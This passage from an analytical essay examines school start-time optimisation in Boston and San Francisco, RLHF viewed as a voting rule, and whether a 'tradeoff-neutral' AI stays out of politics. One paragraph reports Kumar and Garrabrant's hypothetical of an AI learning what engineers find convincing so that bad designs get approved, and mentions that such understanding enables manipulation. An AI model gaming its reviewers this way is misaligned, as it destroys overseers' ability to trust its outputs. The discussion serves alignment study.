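4. Start with any timetable, pick a few schools at random, and find the best times for them while holding all the others fixed. Repeat with new random groups until nothing improves.

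If the groups contain *n* schools, anyone who wants to improve on the final timetable has to change at least *n* + 1 schools at once. The result is therefore efficient on the measured goals, or close to it. Different weights lead to different timetables, and the team explored tens of thousands of tradeoffs in this way. (Some efficient options, like river plan M, are out of reach whatever the weights.)

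One chart plotted the number of buses against a score for how well start times matched the preferences families and staff gave in a survey. Each extra point on that score could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars. Bertsimas and colleagues report that the district had never before been able to see any of the tradeoffs in setting start times.

The district had begun asking people about their priorities in 2016. The law professor Ellen Goodman reports 17 community meetings and about 10,000 students, relatives and staff who took part in some way, in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*. They disagreed about start times, even within a single school. At Boston Renaissance, which opened at 7:30, only 17% of parents listed that time as their favourite. But the district found more agreement on broad goals. People wanted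 high schools to start after 8 a.m., elementary schools to finish before 4 p.m., and schools with many special-education students to get priority. They also wanted any bus savings to go to classrooms, and all of this to be done equitably.

On 6 December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously adopted a policy with these goals. The next day the district published a new start time for every school.

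| | Old timetable | New timetable |
|---|---|---|
| High school students starting before 8 a.m. | 74% | 6% |
| Elementary students finishing after 4 p.m. | 33% | 15% |
| White students starting between 8 and 9 a.m. | 39% | About 54% |
| White elementary students starting before 8 a.m. | 10% | Just under half |
| Latino elementary students starting before 8 a.m. | 27% | Just under half |
| Black elementary students starting before 8 a.m. | 31% | Just under half |

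The new timetable would also have freed as much as $18 million for classrooms. It dominated the old one on early high school starts, late elementary finishes and money. In a chart comparing several scenarios, Bertsimas and colleagues labelled the district's choice "Optimal".

The plan would have given about 54% of students in every major racial group the favoured start between 8 and 9 a.m., an improvement for each group. But the elementary school figures in WGBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) show that it would have equalised very early starts by making them more common in all three groups.

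### Who objected

The plan changed the start times of 84% of schools, or 105 of 125 according to WBUR (2017). Seventeen schools would open at least two hours earlier and five at least two hours later, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Parents are pushing back on rescheduled school start times*. The Mendell Elementary School would finish at 1:55 p.m. instead of 4:10 p.m. One father there, a lawyer whose wife also worked, expected after-school care to cost parents thousands of dollars more.

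Under the plan, the Henderson School, which teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other students, would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30. One three-year-old there had a feeding tube and a walker, and her family needed almost two hours to get out of the house. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile children. The plan was also meant to let high school students sleep later, and the Henderson taught high school students too. Another parent wondered whether anybody had considered that the school should be taken "out of the mix".

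Many high school students and their parents celebrated online, and a mother of three at the Henderson looked forward to having her children home earlier. But a petition against the plan gathered over 8,000 signatures, and more than 80 people signed up to complain at the School Committee's meeting on 13 December. Superintendent Tommy Chang told the mostly white audience that the old timetable had privileged white children and that the new one would be fairer.

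Civil rights groups rejected that defence. In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times*, the Boston branch of the NAACP and two other organisations applauded later starts for high schools but predicted that the plan as a whole would disproportionately harm families of colour, and said that no research supported a 7:15 start for the youngest children. In a letter quoted by the Boston Teachers Union, two of the groups pointed out that parents of colour more often have low-wage jobs, which make it harder to plan around a school day that ends at 1:15 or 1:55, or to pay for care afterwards. According to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), after-school care at one elementary school cost $325 a month per child, while a family of four at the poverty line had about $2,100 a month to live on.

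This objection is to the choice of measure. An early finish is harder on a parent who can't leave work, so giving every racial group the same share of early starts doesn't burden them equally.

Joi Ito of MIT, who had co-written a newspaper article criticising the plan, describes in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* how the research team later showed him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, although white families made up only about 15% of the school population, and Ito came to think that the plan had been better for most people. The photograph is fair evidence that the protest was unrepresentative, but it doesn't show who stood to lose. Bertsimas and colleagues had found that schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates to the start-time survey, so both the protest and the survey probably underrepresented poorer families.

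Chang withdrew the timetable on 22 December. His letter conceded that the timetable had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended" (*Read Boston superintendent's letter on decision not to implement the new school*, 2017). In Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools' Re-evaluation of Bell Times*, the civil rights groups welcomed the delay but still wanted high schools to start later. The district kept its new bus routes.

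### Agreeing on goals without seeing the results

In the Bay State Banner, parents and students from the Boston Education Justice Alliance acknowledged that most parents at the meetings had supported later high school starts. But they wrote that nobody had asked those parents whether they would accept earlier elementary starts in return, and that none of the parents knew more schools would open at 7:30 or earlier.

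A small example shows how far apart the two questions can be. Suppose a district has three schools and only enough buses to serve one at a time. Everybody agrees that high schools should start later and elementary schools should finish earlier. If the two elementary schools are the same size, these two timetables meet both goals equally well:

| School | Now | Timetable 1 | Timetable 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
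| High school | 7:30 | 9:30 | 9:30 |
| Ash Elementary | 8:30 | 8:30 | 7:30 |
| Birch Elementary | 9:30 | 7:30 | 8:30 |

If families like 8:30 best, those at Ash want timetable 1 and those at Birch want timetable 2. The agreed goals give no basis for choosing between the timetables, and a parent at either school could support both goals and still be dismayed by the result. Adding stability as a goal might not help, because timetable 1 changes start times at fewer schools, while timetable 2 avoids moving any elementary school's start time by two hours.

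With 125 schools, no parent could have worked out what the goals meant for their own child, and the district told them only after the vote. Goodman thinks it should have let families experiment with a draft. She also proposes a "due process tool" that would show how changing the result for one person or neighbourhood affects everyone else. With it, a Henderson parent could have seen how many extra buses were needed to keep the 8:30 start. The district instead suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools. One mother of five, who already couldn't afford after-school care, asked the School Committee who would pay for it. The plan did not set aside any of the savings to compensate families like hers.

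Ito also thinks the district should have explained the tradeoffs better. He believes people who understood what the software was optimizing would have agreed that the new timetable was better on the whole. He may be right, but parents can believe a timetable is best for the city and still fight to have another school take the 7:15 start. Ito himself doubts that privileged families would have given up their good start times voluntarily, and Goodman concedes that too many families might have found the changes unacceptable however well the district explained them.

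Showing people the alternatives could even make this fight worse. Families at Ash who learn that timetable 1 exists have a new grievance if the district picks timetable 2. The Boston Globe reported in *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) that the algorithm, if anything, "fueled the conflict and made the choices stark".

### San Francisco's spreadsheet

In December 2020 the operations chief of the San Francisco Unified School District (SFUSD) asked Delarue for help. A new California law gave districts until July 2022 to start middle schools no earlier than 8 a.m. and high schools no earlier than 8:30. Delarue, Martin and a third researcher, Zhen Lian, set out to avoid what had gone wrong in Boston. According to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now works, they used a simpler estimate of bus costs so the software could produce a timetable in tens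 of seconds instead of Boston's 30 minutes. They then generated a few thousand timetables within the bus budget and built a Google spreadsheet to explore them. Officials ticked boxes to impose constraints, and the spreadsheet returned the best timetables that met them. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) adds that officials could compare costs, community preferences and disruption to existing routines.

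The researchers deliberately kept timetables that were only "good enough". This gives some protection against overlooking unmeasured goals, such as the orchard beside the dangerous road junction, because officials can notice a timetable just off the objective frontier that suits teachers or families better. The timetable officials chose gave many neighbouring elementary schools matching finishing times so that teachers could train together.

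Delarue, Lian and Martin report in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* that the district changed the schedules of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year. The district's announcement, SFUSD (2021), predicted savings of about $3 million and described a milder change, with 48 schools keeping their old start time and only 15 moving by an hour or more. "All 133" probably refers to the whole weekly schedule, since every school also got one early finish a week. The district still had the same three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30, in 2025–26.

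In spring 2022 the district surveyed parents and staff about the change. Delarue and colleagues describe a survey of about 27,000 people, and INFORMS reports that a majority approved. In *Surprise?*, a student paper, Patel (2023) analyzed 6,304 responses and found an average satisfaction of 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. If 27,000 is the number of people invited, which would fit the response rates Patel gives for individual schools, fewer than a quarter replied.

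| Respondents | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Parents whose school got their first-choice time | 4.09 |
| Parents whose school got their second choice | 2.73 |
| Parents whose school got their third choice | 1.84 |
| Asian | 3.41 |
| White | 3.24 |
| African American | 2.98 |

Whether parents got the time they wanted made much more difference than their race did. If everyone in the sample falls into one of the first three rows, the averages imply that between 39% and 63% had gotten their first choice. Patel also reweighted the responses to match the district's population by race and several other characteristics, which raised the average by at most 0.04. But reweighting can't correct the average if satisfied people were more or less likely to reply than dissatisfied people in the same group.

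### Why one timetable survived

The two districts differed in too many ways to tell how much each difference mattered, but the details make some explanations more plausible than others.

The size of the changes is a more likely explanation than short notice. Goodman criticises Boston for publishing its timetable only nine months before it would take effect, but San Francisco gave families less than twelve weeks. In Boston, start times would have moved by two hours or more at 22 schools, about 18%. In San Francisco, only about 12% of the schools on the district's list had their start times moved by even one hour. A parent whose child's start time moves by two hours may have to change jobs or pay for care, and knows whom to blame. The benefits of Boston's plan, such as better sleep for teenagers and more money for classrooms, were spread across the city and harder to picture.

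Boston's four main goals did not include keeping start times stable, whereas San Francisco's officials could see how much disruption each option would cause. Goodman suggests that Boston could have won more support by giving stability more weight, though the result would have been somewhat less equitable. Some loss of equity seems hard to avoid, because keeping more of the old start times would have preserved more of the advantage they gave white children and richer neighbourhoods. The families who would have gained most from stability were often those the old start times already suited.

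The law probably mattered a great deal. Boston's protesters could demand the old timetable, and they got it. A fallback to the status quo is most valuable to people who are already doing well, as with the farmers' veto when the region already follows plan P. In San Francisco, the old high school times were about to become illegal, so the district could not have kept its whole timetable for long. The pandemic had also disrupted people's routines, because schools had not used their old hours for more than a year.

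It is less clear who took part in San Francisco. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) blame Boston's failure on stakeholders feeling excluded. They say parents and principals were among the people who used the interactive tools to explore San Francisco's options. But UVA Darden, INFORMS and the summary of the original research all describe tools for policymakers. Martin worked on both projects, so his later account deserves some weight, but it would be risky to treat San Francisco as proof that parents will accept a timetable once they can explore the alternatives. If officials were the main users, neither district tried what Goodman and Ito recommend.

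Boston shows that a good algorithm and wide consultation on goals don't guarantee an acceptable plan. San Francisco did change its start times with this kind of software. To find out whether showing families their own results helps, researchers would need to compare many districts, including some that publish draft times before the vote and some that don't.

### Choice by officials and consent by families

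Neither district asked families for their consent. In Boston the School Committee adopted the policy and the superintendent dropped the timetable. In San Francisco officials chose from the spreadsheet, and the survey went out about eight months after the new times took effect. According to SFUSD (2022), it covered only elementary and K-8 schools and asked people for their preferences among the three start times already in use. The results could inform later changes, but the district had already decided to keep the current times for the following year, except at three schools due to move to 9:30.

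Approval after the fact isn't consent. People may have adjusted to a timetable they would have rejected, and a satisfied majority can't consent on behalf of the parents who got their third choice. Public officials can reasonably argue that they have the authority to set school hours without everyone's agreement. But then the timetable's legitimacy comes from that authority and how they used it, and its efficiency adds little. Bertsimas and colleagues hoped that software would let leaders decide by "an objective standard agreed upon by the community", but their survey showed broad disagreement about what time any particular school should start.

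Drossman and colleagues have since tested whether AI agents could handle some of the conversation between experts and stakeholders. They built a simplified version of the San Francisco problem with ten schools and three start times, giving 59,049 possible timetables. One AI model played a stakeholder, such as a principal, with a hidden score for every timetable, and described its preferences as an ordinary person would. Another model talked with it to try to find a good timetable. In nearly 3,500 conversations, the simulated stakeholder ended up with its best possible timetable 65% of the time, compared with 17% after a single exchange. An assistant like this could help a Henderson parent decide what to ask for. But each conversation served only one stakeholder, so ten principals who each used the assistant might end up with ten different timetables.

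## How do AI systems trained on many people's preferences settle disagreements?

A company that trains a chatbot on the judgements of thousands of people usually ends up with one model, so it has to combine their preferences. The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. The company pools these choices to train a *reward model*, a program that gives higher scores to the kinds of answers people tended to prefer. Further training then pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers.

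*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method treats the raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as errors about a shared truth. That is sensible for arithmetic, but when raters disagree because they have different values, the training procedure is in effect a voting rule.

### What the votes leave out

Suppose 70% of raters mildly prefer answer A, which is worth 1 point to them, and the other 30% strongly prefer answer B, which is worth 5 points to them. Each group gets nothing from the answer it doesn't prefer. If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, A gets 70% of the votes and the higher reward. But if points are comparable across people, average welfare is 0.7 under A and 1.5 under B.

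Real raters are less predictable. The usual statistical model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, assumes that a rater who values A *d* points more than B picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), so raters who care more choose more consistently. The raters with the mild preference then pick A 73% of the time, and those with the strong preference pick B more than 99% of the time. Overall, A still wins, with 51.4% of the votes. A would get the same share in a population where everybody valued it 0.055 points more than B, and in that population, unlike in the first, A would be better on average. The pooled votes alone can't distinguish the two populations.

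Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions, asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one is enough to recover the spread of preferences. The time a rater takes to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel. With such data, a developer could aim for the highest average welfare or a more equal distribution, but would still have to choose between them.

When there are more than two answers and the reward model can give each one any score, it ranks them by their Borda scores, meaning how often each one beats a randomly drawn rival. The best fit makes each answer's predicted win rate equal to its actual win rate. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, answers that win more often get higher scores.

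Training on many people's preferences is also sensitive to near-copies, as the Borda count is to river plan E. Chatbots constantly produce near-copies because they can phrase one answer in many ways. One remedy is to give less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

A practical reward model must score answers that no rater has seen, so it uses a formula based on the answers' features instead of setting each score separately. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest such formula, a weighted sum of the features, and proves that even the best-fitting weights can reverse a preference that all the raters share.

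In an example with two features, detail and warmth, most raters like both equally, while the rest want as little detail as possible and don't care about warmth.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to 60% of raters | Value to the other 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Paragraph | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Plain sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friendly sentence | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

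Everybody prefers the friendly sentence to the plain one. The two groups rank the plain sentence, the paragraph and the essay in opposite orders, so the vote on each pair of those three splits 60 to 40. The best fit to these votes puts the paragraph's score halfway between the other two. But the essay differs from the paragraph only in detail, while the paragraph is both more detailed and warmer than the plain sentence, so the two gaps can be equal only if the scores give warmth no weight.

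Suppose raters compare each pair of the first three answers 1,000 times, but compare the two sentences only ten times. The best-fitting score is then about 0.27 × detail + 0.01 × warmth, which gives the plain sentence 0 and the friendly one −0.025. If a chatbot had to choose between the two sentences, this reward would push it towards the plain one, which every rater likes less and which is off the welfare frontier.

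The lopsided data make the example simple, but Ge and colleagues proved that reversals can happen even when every rater compares every pair. They designed a different way of combining rankings, which uses the results of majority contests between answers and is also required to respect unanimity. This method prevents the reversals, but adopting it would mean giving up the way developers normally fit reward models.

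Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, asked whether the normal method could be repaired instead. They proved that reversals remain possible even with a more flexible formula, whether it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two upwards and suitable limits on its weights. For polynomials of degree two, eight answers and three raters are enough to produce a reversal. A more flexible formula could avoid reversals on those eight answers, but not on some larger set. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same is true of the much larger networks behind chatbots. Nobody has proved this, and none of these theorems establishes how often reversals happen.

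Complete agreement is rare among many raters. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when a developer trains a model on a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and treats each principle as a voter. One answer is quite often better than another on all three. In a reversal, the worse answer gets the higher reward, so the model misses the objective frontier.

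Hollender and Kraiczy propose changing the data. In the example, the ten comparisons between the sentences had little influence because they were few and the sentences differed so little. They proved that a weighted-sum formula respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every possible direction of difference evenly, all the differences have the same size, and at least two voters want different things. Covering the directions evenly is not enough by itself. Rescaling the differences is easy, but covering every direction may require new data. It is also unclear what "evenly" should mean, because measuring warmth in units half as large makes an even set of comparisons uneven, much as stretching an axis moved the bend in the lung committee's chart.

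### From preferences to impacts

A model that respects unanimity can end up at any of many points on the Pareto frontier. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate which one it reaches. The paper assumes that the AI makes many choices, each between two options, and that each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the options' features.

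An AI that allocates kidneys might face two types of case equally often. In the first, one patient would gain 8 more years of life than the other but has waited 4 years less. In the second, both would gain the same number of years, but one has waited 4 years longer. Ana gives one point for each year of life gained and one for each year waited. Ben also gives one point for each year of life gained, but four for each year waited.

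1. *Summarise what the AI does.* The *impact vector* lists how much of each feature the AI delivers per case, compared with tossing a coin. If the AI always picks the patient who would live longer in the first type of case and the one who has waited longer in the second, its impact is 2 years of life and 0 years of waiting. If it always picks the longer wait, its impact is −2 years of life and 2 years of waiting.

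2. *Calculate each person's welfare.* Multiply each part of the impact by the person's points and add up the results. The first policy gives Ana 2 and Ben 2. The second gives Ana 0 and Ben 6.

3. *Find all the impacts the AI could have.* In each type of case, it could pick either patient with any probability. Following one policy half the time and another policy the other half produces the average of their impacts. The set of possible impacts is therefore *convex*, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A real model can't set a separate probability for every case, because a single set of weights governs all its choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that such a model can nevertheless reach every impact inside the boundary, and can get as close to the boundary as we like by choosing more decisively.

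4. *Pick a point.* If Ben's points count for less than half as much as Ana's, the first policy has the highest weighted sum. If they count for more than half, the second does. At exactly half, the two policies tie with every mixture of them.

Convexity makes the last step easy to compute, even with thousands of people. But as with Harsanyi's theorem, the weights have to come from somewhere else.

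A developer can also set a minimum. If Ana must get at least 1 point, the best policy tosses a coin in the first type of case and picks the longer wait in the second, which gives Ana 1 point and Ben 4. This policy would also be one of the best available if Ana's points counted twice as much as Ben's. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that minimums always work by adding weight for the people who would otherwise fall below them.

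### Letting a random person decide

Under a *random dictatorship*, the AI handles each case as a randomly chosen person would. Ana and Ben again get 1 and 4, because they disagree only about the first type of case. Nobody can gain by lying about their preferences, just as nobody could when the river stakeholders drew slips. The developer doesn't need to hold a draw, because a single model can match the average results, or come as close to them as we like.

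But a random dictatorship can waste opportunities for compromise. Suppose Ana values citations in a chatbot's answers at 10 points and jokes at −1, while Ben values jokes at 10 and citations at −1. If each dictates half the answers, half will have citations without jokes and half jokes without citations, so each person averages 4.5 points. Always including both would give each person 9. Here the random dictatorship does no better than including each feature at random. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the share of the possible gain it achieves can be arbitrarily small.

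They also found that pooled RLHF closely resembles this procedure. If the mix of questions in training matches the mix in use, the trained model has the same average impact as one that answers each question by copying a randomly drawn rater. In the earlier example, it would give answer A 70% of the time, for an average welfare of 0.94. Optimising harder for reward pushes the model towards always giving A, which would lower the average to 0.7. The model is twice as likely to copy a rater who contributes twice as many comparisons, so whoever recruits the raters also sets their weights, perhaps without realising it.

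Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated preferences from people's real choices in four settings. The table shows how much of the highest possible total gain is lost if everyone has an equal chance of being the dictator. (In trolley problems, people choose which of two groups a vehicle should hit.)

| Setting | Share of the gain lost | Average gap between majority and minority |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points |
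| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 points |

The loss was larger where opinion was more evenly split, but it never came close to the theoretical worst case. In the kidney and food data, people mostly wanted the same things and differed in how much they wanted them. The food figures come from only 19 people, while the chatbot figures come from 2,387.

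The percentages also depend on comparing the strength of different people's preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted the Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, and in that model people who choose consistently appear to have stronger preferences. Someone who wavers because they find a kidney decision agonising would count for less than someone who applies a simple rule without much thought.

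In the chatbot data, pooled RLHF, the random dictatorship and even maximising total welfare all left some raters worse off than a model that chose at random. Setting a minimum prevented this but reduced average welfare, mostly because of the protection given to a small number of people. That reduction might be too large if it only spares a few people a tone they dislike, but reasonable if they would otherwise never get a kidney. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the weights and minimums concentrate power in whoever sets them. They call the choice of who sets them a matter of governance and leave it open.

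### Putting the weights in the prompt

A developer can avoid fixing the weights by letting the user set them. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained a single language model to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, the program draws a set of weights, writes them into the prompt, and rewards the model's answer by the weighted sum of its scores on each objective.

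Earlier methods often trained a separate model for every set of weights on the objectives, or trained one model per objective and blended them afterwards. Others trained a single model but fixed in advance which weights to train it on. This can fail because the difficult weights vary with the objectives. Training mostly on balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it gave a poor frontier for humour and helpfulness. Lee and colleagues' program therefore keeps shifting the training towards the weights on which the model currently does worst. With two or three objectives, it found the best frontier on most tasks in about 9 hours of computing on graphics processors, roughly a tenth of the time needed to train a separate model for each set of weights.

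This lets a user explore the frontier between objectives by editing one sentence. It works well if nobody else has a stake in the answer, but Lee and colleagues' example is a prompt asking how to make a bomb. The people the bomb might injure also have a stake, and they can't set the percentages. A developer can set a minimum level of harmlessness, but then the developer has partly determined the weights. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report who defines such limits and whether the limits suppress some groups more than others.

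The same difficulty arises when neither option is dangerous. Two colleagues might share an assistant that drafts their joint announcements, with one wanting humour set to 80% and the other to 20%. The model can produce either draft. Setting humour to 50% would be a compromise, but averaging is also a rule for combining their preferences, and the colleague who thinks jokes would offend the customers has no particular reason to accept it.

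### When people can have different answers

Often the two colleagues don't need to share. With *personalization*, the 70% of raters who prefer answer A get A, and the 30% who prefer B get B. Everyone gets their favourite, so there is no disagreement to settle, and average welfare is 2.2, higher than under any single policy. A developer can't train a separate model for every user, but Halpern and colleagues describe methods that estimate a user's tastes from a few choices and adjust a shared model to fit them.

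Personalization has drawbacks even when it is possible, because people who hear only what they already like may become more set in their views. A more basic limit is that many decisions can have only one outcome. A kidney goes to one patient, and the region can adopt only one river plan. Giving the farmers an assistant that recommends P and the fishers one that recommends R would please both groups but wouldn't help them choose a plan.

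In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) tested what AI models do when two people need a joint recommendation. Du gave each model both people's ratings of five options. In 1,200 of the cases, the option with the highest total rating differed from the one that was best for the less satisfied person. Half of these cases used invented ratings and half real film ratings.

When the prompt didn't say who should decide how to combine the ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus still recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of these cases. All three performed perfectly when told either to choose the highest total or to favour the less satisfied person. Without such an instruction, they differed in how often they favoured the highest total, so a couple's choice of film could depend on which company's model they asked.

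This changed almost completely with an added instruction not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to consult the user if reasonable approaches led to different choices. The models then recommended an option outright in only one case. In nearly all the others, they explained which approach led to which option and asked how to proceed. The two people then had to agree on a rule, and since they could see which option each rule would pick, each had a reason to argue for the rule that favoured them.

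## Does an AI that leaves tradeoffs to "the humans" stay out of politics?

A *tradeoff-neutral AI* reports the efficient options and their consequences but does not choose among them. Chatbots briefly acted this way when Du told them to consult two people instead of choosing for them. Some people who work on AI safety would like far more powerful systems to follow the same rule. For the river, such a system would list P, Q, R and M with their effects on each stakeholder and leave the choice to the humans.

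### An adviser that knows little about people

*Thoughts on Human Models*, by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, makes the main technical argument for this restraint. It warns against relying on AI systems that learn what people approve of. Suppose an AI designs the public transport for a new city. Engineers test it on invented cities, and its designs look sensible and come with supporting evidence. If the AI knows only about transport, a design that looks good probably is good. But an AI that also knows what engineers find convincing may have found a bad design that looks good, which can be easier than finding a good one.

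For example, suppose half of the AI's designs are good, and the engineers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design is good 90% of the time. If the AI learns enough about the engineers to get 80% of its bad designs approved, an approved design is good only 53% of the time. The engineers are as careful as before, but their review is no longer an independent check. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. They admit that avoiding models of people does not remove the problem entirely, because engineers who keep fixing a system until its designs pass will also tend to select designs that fool them, but they expect this effect to be weaker.

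A system that understands people well is also close to one that can manipulate them, since understanding people includes knowing which mistakes they tend to make. Some bugs also become more dangerous. If a programmer accidentally reverses a system's goal, the result is worse when the goal was to make people happy than when it was to solve puzzles.

This argument works best for the objective frontier. Software can use hydrology and prices to find the river plans that are efficient on cost and flood damage, with little information about what anyone wants. Finding a welfare frontier requires knowing how well the fishers would do under each plan. The stakeholders could score the plans themselves, and then the software would only need to compare three columns of numbers. But they can only score plans that someone has already thought of. A system with no information about Ben's orchard would have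 no reason to suggest the small roundabout.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is hard to see how to put a system without human models to good use. They think an AI trained on human writing is much more likely to learn about people than one trained in an artificial world. Today's leading systems are language models trained on human writing, and instructing one not to choose a plan does not erase what it has learned about persuasion. So the argument is a good reason to use narrow planning software, like Boston's bus scheduler, but a weak reason to trust a chatbot instructed to be neutral.

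The other argument for leaving the choice to people is that they can be held responsible for it. If a regional council chooses P, the fishers can demand reasons from the councillors, take them to court or vote them out. They can't do any of this to the weights in a reward model. This seems to me the stronger argument, although councillors could still deflect blame by pointing out that the software gave them only four plans.

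### The honest broker

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described a similar ideal for human experts in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. He calls an expert who campaigns for P an *issue advocate*, someone who tries to narrow the choice. An *honest broker* tries to expand or at least clarify the choice so that decision-makers can apply their own values. Pielke thought that a committee of experts with different views would usually do this better than one person. He accepted open advocacy but criticised experts who promote a policy while claiming to report only the science.

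Pielke also distinguished two kinds of political problem. If a tornado is approaching, everyone in the building wants to survive, so a good forecast more or less settles what to do. Learning more biology would not settle the abortion debate that way, because people disagree about values. A welfare frontier separates the two kinds of problem within a single dispute. Once the stakeholders accept the forecasts, they can all agree to reject N, but expert advice can't resolve their remaining disagreement over P, Q, R and M.

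### The relocation argument

Critics of the tradeoff-neutral AI can accept all of this and still object that it only moves the political dispute somewhere else. For the river, the argument goes like this:

1. The region will end up with one plan, even if nobody makes a decision.
2. The AI lists P, Q, R and M as efficient but does not provide a way to choose between them.
3. So something else determines the plan: a person, a rule or the plan already in force.
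4. Different people and different rules would produce different plans, and the stakeholders can often predict which.
5. Stakeholders who disagree about the plans therefore have reason to disagree about who should choose and how.

If these premises are right, the stakeholders can continue their dispute over at least five things: who counts as "the humans", which options the AI shows them, what it measures, which decision rule they use, and what happens if they can't agree. The lung committee and the IPCC had trouble with options and measures even though they meant to present the choices fairly. The table below holds options and measures fixed, so in every row the AI gives people the same honest list of plans and scores.

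| Who receives it | How they choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The farmers | They pick their favourite | P |
| All residents, most of whom live in the city | Each votes for a favourite | Q |
| One delegate per stakeholder | They vote on P against Q, then on the winner against R | R |
| One delegate per stakeholder | They need unanimous consent to replace N, the current plan | M |
| One delegate per stakeholder | They need unanimous consent to replace N, but the farmers hold out for P | N |

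All five plans are possible, including N, which everyone knows is worse than M. The AI has been neutral throughout, but someone had to decide where to send its results. If its designers send them to the farmers, they have in effect chosen P.

### Which humans?

Leaving out a stakeholder can change which plan is chosen. Suppose the fishers live across a border and the region considers only its own residents. For the farmers and the city, P is better than R, M and N, so only P and Q remain on the welfare frontier. If failing to agree would give both of them 0, the utilitarian, Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all pick P, which gives the fishers 10. If the region leaves out the farmers instead, all four rules pick Q, which gives the farmers 10. If it leaves out the city, they all pick R, which gives the city 10. The rules disagreed when all three stakeholders were included, and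 M was still a serious candidate, but leaving out any one stakeholder makes all four rules pick the plan that is worst for that stakeholder.

To compute a welfare frontier, an AI needs a list of whose welfare counts. That list could include people who have no vote on the choice, such as children and foreigners. Whether to include them is a political question that must be answered before the AI computes anything.

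A public dispute between AI companies in November 2026 shows how easy it is to skip this question. Some employees of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, think people will and often should hand authority to superintelligent AI, according to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, said he wanted "people to have the agency over the future". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting to surrender human free will and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

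Altman and Amodei both say they want people in charge, but "people" could mean many different groups. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman co-signed, discusses AI from commercial, national and human perspectives. A company's customers, a country's citizens and humanity as a whole could want different things. Amodei was a little more specific in a September interview. Asked whether he would give the technology to the government, he talked about some form of joint oversight by "the right combination of governments". That rules out a single government but leaves open which ones should take part.

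In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely thinks the public was asked the wrong question when about 1,000 Americans helped to revise the principles for Claude. They could suggest how to adjust the AI, but not whether anyone should build it, and Anthropic decided what to do with their suggestions. So even a representative group may have little control if someone else sets its agenda.

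According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei complained that rival executives repeat slogans such as "human control and agency" without taking seriously the difficult questions behind them. His criticism of the slogans is fair, but the phrase "legitimate democratic processes" raises the same difficulty until someone specifies which processes and whose votes count.

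### Choosing a rule for choosing rules

The river stakeholders might try to agree on a decision rule before they discuss the plans. Suppose they are considering three voting agendas that would lead to P, Q and R. If they can predict the results and care about nothing else, they will rank the agendas as they rank the plans, so the majority cycle over the plans becomes a majority cycle over the agendas. Any rule for choosing an agenda would also lead to one of the plans, so they would have the same disagreement about which rule to use.

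Winning a vote held under its own terms can't settle whether a rule should be used, because a rival rule may also win under its own terms. Suppose N is the current plan, unanimous consent would lead to M, and a majority agenda would lead to P. If the group chooses between the two procedures by majority vote, the farmers and the city will choose the majority agenda, since they both prefer P to M. But if the group already requires unanimous consent, including for changes to the procedure, the fishers will refuse and the requirement will stay. In both cases, the group keeps the procedure it starts with.

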